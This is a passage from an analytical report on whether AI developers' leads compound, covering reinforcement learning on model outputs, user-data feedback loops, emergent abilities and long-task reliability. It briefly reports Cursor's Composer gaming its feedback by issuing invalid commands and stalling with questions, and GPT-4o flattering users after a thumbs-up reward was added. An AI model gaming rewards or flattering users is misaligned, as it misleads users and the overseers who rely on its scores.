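The gap widened much more clearly on sudoku. On small four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26%, while the 7-billion model stayed at 2%. In terms of the worked example, the large model's judgement multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.6 and the small model's by about 1. Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of anyone checking a sudoku. On trivia questions, no model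 gained a full percentage point, probably because a model that lacks a fact can't check it either.

Even where self-checking worked, the benefit ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on primary-school arithmetic problems with Qwen-1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, filtering stopped helping after two or three rounds at every size. A developer whose model is a better judge would get a larger one-time boost.

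### Equal scores and unequal progress

Two models that look equally good can respond very differently to the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by working out (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were similarly bad at first. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning with the same settings, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

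The researchers traced the difference to four behaviors: checking results, abandoning approaches that weren't working, setting smaller goals along the way and reasoning backwards from the target. Qwen did all four more often than Llama before reinforcement learning began. Because this training can only strengthen behaviors that appear in successful answers, it had little to strengthen in Llama.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write solutions that displayed the habits, and briefly trained Llama on them before the same reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions reached the wrong answer. Examples of the same length that contained only placeholder text left it at 30 to 35%, so the gain did not come merely from writing longer answers. Extra pretraining on 8.3 million tokens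 of mathematical text, selected and rewritten to contain the habits, also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

A difference that the starting scores didn't show therefore doubled the result within a single training run. Removing it took only 8.3 million tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of pretraining. A follower that knew what its model lacked could fix it before the next run, but one that didn't might waste a lot of money on a larger model, which wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times the size, still rarely abandoned a failing approach. This experiment used one puzzle and small models, but it is the best direct evidence that training on a model's own answers can magnify a small difference.

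### Rewards chosen at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, as if by coin toss. In the worked example this would achieve nothing, because right and wrong answers would be equally likely to earn a reward. But the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. It rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded only incorrect answers, and by 29.1 when they rewarded correct ones. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers did little for Llama models and for OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse.

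Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before reinforcement learning, it did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training, even with random rewards, the model used code in about 90% or more of its answers. The increased use of code explains only part of the improvement. If the model had used code every time and its code answers had been no more accurate than before, it would have scored 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points.

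A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes Qwen's gains from random rewards to a side effect of GRPO. The method limits how far one update can move the model, and this limit favours whatever the model already does often. Gupta and Joshi describe two competing explanations. One is that the test was in Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete the remaining wording for 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The other is that stronger models gain from random rewards regardless of family. On problems from a 2025 competition, which are too recent for any of the models to have seen, incorrect and random rewards changed the score by a few points at most. The dispute is still open, but that result makes it hard to believe that Qwen learned much mathematics from random rewards.

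Some of the gains from reinforcement learning may therefore be abilities that pretraining had already put within reach. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two starting models learned from the same answers and the same random rewards, but one changed more than the other. Two companies could run the same training loop and get very different results for reasons neither could foresee. Qwen's unusual behaviour also weakens much of the other evidence, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model used Qwen.

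### Problems a model never solves

Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success to work with. In GRPO, the model typically writes a small group of answers to each problem. Each answer gets a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not, and the method adjusts the model according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If the answers to a problem all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the adjustments are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Simple filtering has a similar limit when every answer fails, since a perfect verifier would leave no answers to train on.

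A model that rarely solves a problem improves at it almost as slowly as one that never does. With a perfect verifier, Rad and colleagues' equations imply that a success rate $s$ on some problem improves at a speed proportional to $[s(1-s)]^{3/2}$, which is highest at 50%. The table uses this formula to compare models with different starting success rates, and also gives the chance that a group of eight answers contains at least one success.

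| Starting success rate | Groups of eight with a success | Training time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | 1 |
| 10% | 57% | 3 |
| 1% | 8% | 11 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 36 |
| 0% | none | never |

Models that solve 1% and 0.1% of such problems look the same on a benchmark. By this calculation, the weaker model needs more than three times as much training as the stronger one to reach 50%. Two developers could therefore appear equally capable on a new kind of problem shortly before one of them moved far ahead.

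The calculation treats each problem separately, which exaggerates the difference. In real training, practice on easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones until reinforcement learning can work on those too. A developer can also choose problems of the right difficulty for its own model, so a weaker model doesn't have to start with problems it almost never solves. Its progress then depends on having enough problems at every level between the easy ones and the hard ones.

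### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at what it could already do, it can create only a limited lead. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it has this limit by giving models many attempts at each problem. Its measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass@1 shows how reliable a model is, and pass@256 gives a rough idea of everything it can solve.

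After reinforcement learning, models did better on a single attempt, but the base models (the versions before that training) solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

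Several later experiments had similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 primary-school arithmetic problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

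In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the versions they started from. The trained models improved partly by finishing more answers within the length limit and partly by being right more often on problems the base model could already solve. Solving problems that the base model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting problems that only the base model solved. Most of these apparent new successes were flukes. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, 3.5% held up on closer examination.

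Other researchers disagree. One group reported that much longer training, in a project called ProRL, did expand the set of problems a model could solve. Yang tested the second version of that model and found that, at the answer length used in training, its whole gain on physics came from finishing answers within that length. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base version if training follows a curriculum, usually from easier problems to harder ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that new abilities are most likely to appear at the edge of what the base model can do.

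The evidence strongly suggests that training on model-generated data makes open models with up to 32 billion parameters more reliable rather than giving them new abilities. This may not hold for models from the largest companies, which can afford far longer training on far more problems. Their models have proved theorems that no human had proved, but outsiders can't test how often the base models would have found those proofs in a million attempts.

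Greater reliability can still turn a hidden gap into a visible one. Suppose two base models each solve 30% of a set of problems on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts one can solve 80% and the other 70%. If reinforcement learning made each model solve on the first attempt everything it could previously solve in 256, the gap in their first-attempt scores would grow from zero to ten points. It would then stop growing, because neither model would have any abilities from pretraining left to make more reliable. If the training can also add abilities at the edge of what a model can already do, the stronger model would start on the next set of problems sooner, and the gap could keep growing.

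### Model collapse

Models can also get worse when they train on unfiltered text from other models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before, and found that quality fell with every generation, which they called model collapse. The models lost rare material first. Suppose one example in 1,000 contains an unusual fact, and each model learns only from 1,000 examples written by its predecessor. There is a 37% chance that the first batch omits the fact, in which case no later model can learn it.

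Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't throw away their old data. When they added each generation's text to the original human text instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. They also calculated the effect for linear regression, a simple statistical method. The error grows by the same amount each generation if new data replaces the old, reaching ten times its first value after ten generations, but never exceeds about 1.6 times that value if all the data accumulates.

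Collapse is therefore unlikely to widen the gaps between developers, since they can all keep the human text they already have. Newcomers can still get large public collections of text from before chatbot output became common online. A reliable verifier also protects against collapse by removing bad examples before the next model trains on them.

### Running without new human data

The simplest training loop without human answers uses voting. The model answers each question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, only 37% of these majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the majority answer and so rightly got no reward. This method can help a great deal on small sets of problems, and it raised a Qwen model's score on problems from a 2024 mathematics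 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

Models eventually get worse in longer training runs on large sets of problems when the rewards come from their own judgement. In one study, this happened with every such reward, and even the most stable settings failed by about 1,000 steps. In one run that used voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the training score kept rising. A small amount of outside checking prevents most of this. In one study, correct answers for 20% of the problems were enough, provided the researchers chose those problems carefully. In another, using Lean to check the majority answer worked almost as well as having all the correct answers. Such checks would give a leader little advantage, because followers can use them too.

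Models can also write their own pretraining text. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Zitong Yang (2026) trained a model on pairs of related documents to write new documents from existing ones, then added its output to the training data, without using a stronger model. Yang compared this with repeating a fixed collection of human text and with using 20 times as much human text, keeping the amount of training the same. The model's own documents gave about 43% of the benefit of the extra human text at three billion parameters and 58% at six billion. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if that share keeps rising with size, the companies with the most compute will find it easiest to replace scarce text.

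A system can improve greatly by training on its own data when a perfect verifier checks the results. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and learned Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game deciding every winner without error. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In training, its opponent was about as strong as it was, so it also won roughly half its games, the rate at which learning is fastest in Rad and colleagues' equations. But DeepMind published the method, and seven months later Facebook released an open program based on it that could also beat top professionals.

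Language models can do something similar with computer code. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent programming puzzles and solve them, and checked the answers by running the code. The model earned rewards for inventing puzzles that it could solve only some of the time, so it kept producing problems it could learn from. Models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on average across coding and mathematics tests. The larger models' lead grew, although all three used the same method and verifier. But the method is public and running code takes little compute, so a rival with an equally good base model could probably get the same gain.

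## Whether data from users gives the leader a growing advantage

An AI company can record what its customers asked for and which answers they kept. Rivals can't download that record the way they can download a proof checker. If a better model draws more users, and their data makes the next model better, a small lead in popularity could turn into a growing lead in ability. People in business often call this a data network effect.

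*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that market power in AI increasingly comes from controlling how new data is produced, rather than from owning a large stock of old data. By contrast, *Rethinking Competition Regulation in Generative AI* (2025), a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that developers can buy or freely download the training data they need, and that startups compete well against companies with far more user data.

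For the loop to work, usage has to show what a good answer would have been. When someone searching the web clicks on the third result and doesn't come back, the click shows which page the search engine should have put first. But if a chatbot user asks for medical advice and then leaves, the developer can't tell whether the advice was good. The data must also be hard to get elsewhere, and the developer has to train on it before it becomes outdated.

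The data also has to stay valuable as it accumulates. A smart thermostat quickly learns when its owner likes the heating on, and in *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright think this helps explain why the first company to sell one soon faced strong competitors. But in self-driving cars, the last fraction of a percent of accuracy may be worth more than all the earlier gains, because it makes the car safe enough to sell widely. Even then, rivals can copy an improvement without the data if they can see it in the product.

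### A model of two competing firms

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, put the loop into a mathematical model. An incumbent and an entrant compete over many periods, and in each period one of them wins all the customers. A firm's product is worth $s + f(N)$ to a customer, where $s$ is its quality without any customer data and $f(N)$ is what the firm has learned from the $N$ periods in which it has already served customers. Winning customers now brings data for later, so both firms may sell below cost to get them. The entrant wins if its advantage in $s$ is at least

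$$\Delta = (1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \delta^{j}\left[f_I(N_I+j) - f_E(N_E+j)\right]$$

The subscripts $I$ and $E$ stand for incumbent and entrant, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is how much a firm values next period's profit compared with this period's. $\Delta$ is a weighted average, over current and future periods, of how far the incumbent's learning if it won every period from now on would exceed the entrant's if the entrant did. Whichever firm wins the first period wins all the later ones, more easily each time until it has nothing left to learn.

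Suppose that each period of serving customers adds one point to the incumbent's quality, up to a ceiling of ten, and that $\delta$ is 0.9. The entrant has no data yet. The table shows how many points better the entrant's product must be at the start for it to win. A negative number means that it can win with a slightly worse product.

| Incumbent's past periods | Entrant learns equally well | Entrant learns 1.5 times as much | Entrant learns twice as much |
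|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | −0.1 | −3.0 |
| 10 or more | 4.1 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

The barrier to entry grows while the incumbent is learning, then stays at 4.1 points. An entrant that learns 1.5 times as much from the same customers narrowly wins if it arrives early, but loses if it arrives late with an otherwise equal product. One that learns twice as much wins either way. Such an entrant is plausible because AI developers keep finding better learning methods.

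The shape of the learning curve also matters. If data is useless until a firm has some large minimum amount, a technical advance that brings both firms closer to that minimum helps the leader, which reaches it first. Once both are past the minimum, an advance that brings them closer to the curve's ceiling helps the follower.

Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning that improves the product for everyone from learning that improves it only for the user who supplied the data. A chatbot that remembers a user's preferences may keep that user from leaving, but the memory doesn't attract new users.

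### What search engines learn from searches

Web search is the best-measured case. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. They varied how much data from past searches it could use, while keeping its algorithm and its index of web pages the same. Assessors then rated the results for almost 500 queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing where the results came from.

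For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was still rising when Cliqz used all of its data, and its results were well behind Google's. A typical rare query came up about once a week in Cliqz's data, but together such queries made up 74% of the traffic. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

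Klein and colleagues describe other studies that found a similar pattern. In the logs of two large search engines, users clicked on the top result more often when the query had a longer history, but each addition to the history helped less than the one before. When a smaller Chinese search engine lost access to the market leader's data, clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

As a rough calculation, suppose a search engine answers a query well once its users have entered it a certain number of times. Suppose also that there are a billion different queries, with the second most popular half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Each tenfold increase in users then lets the engine answer rarer queries well, which make up about 11 percentage points more of its traffic. An engine with ten times its rival's users therefore leads by about 11 points, whether both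 are small or both are large, until it answers every query well. The lead grows only if better results also win it a larger share of users.

A model by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller, which Klein and colleagues summarise, predicts that user data gives the leader a growing advantage. In the model, this data makes innovation cheaper, so the leader can quickly copy whatever a smaller rival invents. Investors expect this and don't fund the rival, and the market tips towards a monopoly. The leader then has little reason to innovate either, so a growing market share needn't mean faster progress.

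### What the courts found about Google

In August 2024 a US federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text advertising. He found that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing does in more than 17 years, a rate about 16 times as high. In a sample of 3.7 million different queries, 93% appeared only on Google and about 5% only on Bing. Google therefore has far more data on the rare queries where Cliqz struggled.

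According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, the court called data on queries and clicks "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage". But it also concluded that Google gained some of this data through illegal exclusive contracts with companies that distribute search engines, such as phone makers. Those contracts would have sent Google many users even if a rival had been slightly better, so its long dominance is weaker evidence than it seems that user data gives the leader a growing advantage.

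The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share some of the data with qualified competitors. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) extends this to companies that make AI chatbots, and names OpenAI among the existing competitors. In Hagiu and Wright's model, such orders can also give an entrant less reason to cut its prices to gather its own data, because it expects to receive the leader's.

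Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, testified that click and query data would help the part of ChatGPT that searches the web, but that the language model itself needed no help. The Justice Department quoted this testimony in its slides for the court. OpenAI stood to gain from the order, so his claim about search isn't neutral. His claim about the language model is plausible, though, because a language model learns mainly from text and can often answer a question that no user has asked before.

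### Coding tools that learn from their users

Programmers accept or reject the code an AI suggests, which gives AI companies feedback similar to a search engine's clicks. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a model called Tab that predicts the programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains how the company uses reinforcement learning to train Tab on users' reactions.

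In a simplified version of the method, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives about 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. Most of the gain seems to have come from showing people fewer suggestions they didn't want.

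Cursor later used the same approach on Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release an improved version every five hours. In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor measured these modest gains on its own product, and only against an earlier version of Composer.

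Composer also learned to exploit the feedback. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems, but having more users would not have prevented them. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become clearer but less frequent as AI systems work alone for hours at a time, which would slow the loop.

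GitHub got similar-looking gains by training its coding assistant, Copilot, differently. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a model trained on code from nearly 10 million repositories and on synthetic examples, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and relevant code. The acceptance rate for its suggestions rose by 12%, and users kept 20% more of the suggested characters. GitHub used its customers' reactions to test the model, which takes far fewer users than training on those reactions would.

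### Conversations and thumbs-up buttons

Developers want more of this data. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026, it would train on individual users' interactions with Copilot unless they opted out. GitHub said data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, but it gave no figure. If consumers agree, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company train on their chats and coding sessions and keep that data for five years.

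Both companies exclude their business customers' data, and Anthropic also excludes data from its developer interface. A developer could therefore gain many professional users and learn very little from them. Neither company has published a measured gain from ordinary users' conversations, so the policies are better evidence of the companies' hopes than of a working feedback loop.

Feedback from conversations can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, partly by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days and later said the added reward had probably weakened the model's safeguards against flattery. More ratings wouldn't have solved this, because people often approve of flattery.

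### BloombergGPT

The financial data company Bloomberg tried to use its private archive to build a better model. In March 2023 it described BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters. It had gathered 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text for the project. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4 on public tests. On questions that required calculations from company reports, BloombergGPT scored 43% and GPT-4 scored 76%. BloombergGPT did better than GPT-4 at picking out the names of people and companies.

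GPT-4 came out two weeks before Bloomberg published its paper, so the specialised model was behind on most of these tasks from the start. OpenAI had probably used about a hundred times as much compute, enough to outweigh Bloomberg's better selection of text.

But people often read too much into BloombergGPT. Most of its financial text came from the web, and Bloomberg's own writing made up less than 1% of the training data. None of the text recorded how customers reacted to the model's answers. The case shows that a specialised collection may not make up for a much smaller training run, but it is weak evidence about the value of new data collected from users every day.

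### A lead that depends on current traffic

Cursor is a better test, since it collects a large number of reactions from programmers every day. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor's newer model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark, just behind the 64.8% of Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Opus 4.7. In a separate comparison, Composer cost $0.44 per task, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, cost $4.14 with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. User data may have helped a smaller company get close to the frontier cheaply, but it didn't put Cursor ahead even on its own benchmark.

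Cursor's training method also limits how large an advantage can grow. The method needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so reactions to older versions soon lose most of their training value. The model keeps what it has learned, but Cursor can't stockpile the data, and a rival that won over Cursor's users would start receiving equally fresh data within hours.

More traffic also brings diminishing returns. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a company with 100 times as many users can detect differences about a tenth as large. This helps the company refine its product, but the gain is small for such a large difference in users.

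The evidence from search supports a lasting lead on rare queries. That lead is roughly fixed for a given ratio of users and grows if the leader's share of users grows. For language models, the published evidence supports only a modest and probably temporary lead. No published experiment has tested the effect of user data on language models as Klein and colleagues did for the search engine Cliqz, so a larger effect inside the biggest companies remains possible. A larger effect would be most likely on long professional tasks that no automatic test can score, where the customer may be the only one who knows whether the work was good. For now, users probably help the leader more through revenue, which pays for more compute, than through their data.

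## Whether small differences in training produce sudden differences in ability

Better methods, better data and more users mostly improve a model gradually. A gap between developers could still open suddenly if some abilities are absent until a model reaches a certain level of general ability and then appear almost complete. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether this happens.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

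In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no arithmetic questions right. Scores rose sharply only in the version with about 13 billion parameters, which took roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations to train. The smaller models' scores were flat, so extrapolating from them would not have predicted the rise.

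Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created many of these jumps. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and the model gets a point only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, scores rose smoothly instead of jumping. More than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities they found in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option above all the others.

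In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by loss instead of size. They trained models with up to 32 billion parameters on the same data and found that models with equal loss did about equally well on tests, whatever their size. On some tests, including the broad exam MMLU and a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The pattern remained when the researchers used scores that give partial credit, so the scoring rule can't fully explain it.

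In these experiments, scores began to improve once loss fell below 2.2, but they climbed gradually rather than jumping to full ability. A developer whose model had just passed that threshold would have been only a few points ahead of one whose model hadn't.

### Tasks with no partial credit

The scoring method explains why a curve jumps, but a customer may care about exactly that score. Wei pointed out that someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and gains little from an answer that is close. Similarly, one false step invalidates a proof, and a program that crashes on its last instruction may be useless.

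Long tasks make this much more important. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and can't recover from a mistake. It finishes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$, so the length at which it has even odds of success is

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Reliability per step | Length with even odds | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
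| 99% | 69 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An ordinary benchmark could easily miss these differences. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, around 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A test with that many errors can't distinguish a model that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 99.9% of the time.

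But the table makes the initial differences look smaller than they are. A model that is 99.5% reliable makes half as many mistakes as one that is 99% reliable and can handle tasks twice as long. If every developer halves its error rate every four months, a follower with twice the leader's error rate is four months behind and stays that far behind as tasks get longer.

Success on any single task also takes a while to rise. To go from 10% to 90% success on a task of fixed length, a model has to cut its error rate by a factor of about 22, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If the error rate halves every four months, this takes nearly 18 months. If the follower makes twice as many errors as the leader, its success rate is roughly the square of the leader's. When the leader succeeds half the time, the follower succeeds a quarter of the time. This 25-point gap is the largest possible between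 them.

A small difference in reliability can become a large difference in the resources needed to finish a long task. Suppose a proof checker can recognise a correct answer, so a developer can keep trying until one attempt works. On a task with 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time needs about 1.7 attempts on average, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time needs about 2.7. On a task with 1,000 steps, they need about 150 and 23,000. The second model's error rate is twice the first's on both tasks, but on the longer one it needs about 150 times as many attempts.

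The follower can avoid most of this extra work if it can check for errors as it goes. If it divides the task into ten parts and checks each one before going on, it needs only about 2.7 times the work of a single error-free attempt, compared with 1.7 times for the leader. So all-or-nothing tasks separate developers most when nobody can detect an error until the end.

### Long tasks in experiments and at work

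In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested the arithmetic. They gave each model a list of words, each with a number, then showed it words from the list and asked it to keep a running total of their numbers. The model already had the plan and the facts it needed, so the test measured only whether it could carry out many easy steps in a row.

Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn. Among models that reasoned before answering, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go, while Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432. Both must have been right on well over 99% of steps, so a short test would have shown little difference between them.

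Reliability also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns and found that the more mistakes a model saw, the more new ones it made. This small feedback loop within a single task would make a slightly less reliable model fall further behind than the formula predicts. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models largely avoided it. Since every leading developer now sells reasoning models, the loop probably matters less to gaps between the best models than it would have in 2023.

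The research organisation METR measures more realistic tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It estimates, with wide margins of error, that GPT-4 succeeds on half of tasks that take about four minutes, and GPT-5 on half of those that take about three hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, twice as long as GPT-5.2. Under the formula, halving the error rate is enough to produce a twofold lead.

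Points on the Epoch index convert into task lengths fairly regularly. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each doubling in the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time corresponds to about five points. The eight-point lead of closed models over open-weight ones would then correspond to tasks about three times as long. If the gap in points stays the same, the ratio of task lengths does too.

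These figures come from tasks with a clear right answer, and real work is much messier. According to Naam, internal data from OpenAI and Google show models reaching 80% success only on tasks that take people about 16 and nine minutes, respectively. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. (The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.) Part of the difference arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert inside a company does the same job much faster. But if many real tasks fail because the instructions were unclear, a model that makes fewer mistakes won't complete many more of them. The formula is most relevant to work like mathematics and programming, where the goal is precise and one mistake can ruin the result.

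### One training recipe, two outcomes

The most direct way to test whether small differences produce sudden gaps is to train a model many times with the same method, data and computing power, changing only the seed. The seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, including the model's starting parameter values and the order of its data.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues did this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). One of their tasks was adding numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes, runs with identical recipes split into two groups, one that could do it well and one that did it badly, with few in between.

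This gives a third explanation for the jumps that Wei and colleagues described. As models get larger, the share of runs that end up in the good group rises gradually, but a developer normally trains only one model at each size. Its chart will show a sudden jump if the small model lands in the bad group and the next one lands in the good group, and will look smooth if both land in the same group. Rosie Zhao and colleagues could produce either chart by choosing the seed. They saw similar splits in multiple-choice questions and grammar, and the splits remained when they used continuous scores.

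An older experiment shows that an ordinary test can hide such a split. In 2020 Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

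Suppose a new ability appears in 60% of runs with the leader's recipe and 50% of runs with the follower's. If each company trains one model, there is a 30% chance that only the leader gets the ability and a 20% chance that only the follower does. So half the time only one company has the ability, and being slightly ahead has little effect on which one. The company that missed out can train again, and its chance of success rises as its recipe improves. This kind of luck creates gaps but doesn't make them grow. It could have lasting effects only if the company that got the ability used it to speed up its research before the other company's next run.

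How often this happens at the frontier is unknown, because nobody publishes repeated runs of a model that costs many millions of dollars to train. Results from small general-purpose models are mostly reassuring. Oskar van der Wal and colleagues pretrained Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters from ten random seeds each, and reported in 2025 that all but a few runs developed in much the same way. This fits the other experiments, because runs can have similar averages on broad tests and still differ in one narrow ability. Large companies can also correct an unlucky training run. They can compare versions during later training and add examples of whatever is missing, as Gandhi and colleagues did when they taught Llama the reasoning habits that Qwen already had.

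### OpenAI's record of losses

The most important evidence for thresholds at the frontier is Pachocki's loss record, in which OpenAI matches falling loss with new abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of reasoning written out step by step. Below 0.8, the models became far better at cybersecurity and mathematics. The burst of mathematical results came at about 0.76, after OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year.

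Pachocki says it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects more to appear at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, goes further and says that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would fall where on the chart. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* had made the same complaint about loss curves in general. A straight line on a loss chart is little help in predicting when a model will be able to reorganise a large program by itself.

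The mathematics is the best candidate for a real threshold, because a year of attempts had produced nothing comparable. But an open problem is an extreme case of all-or-nothing scoring. If a proof takes 300 steps, then by the formula a model that is 99% reliable at each step has a 5% chance of completing it, and one that is 99.9% reliable has a 74% chance. Steady improvement could therefore look sudden in a list of solved problems. It would look even more sudden if the company changed models in large steps, and OpenAI's chart shows only 13 models over about four years.

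The loss also fell unusually fast in 2026, which would make new abilities appear close together even if each developed gradually as loss declined. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation for the speed, that OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs larger and may then have applied two years of accumulated research at once.

### Larger leaps near the floor

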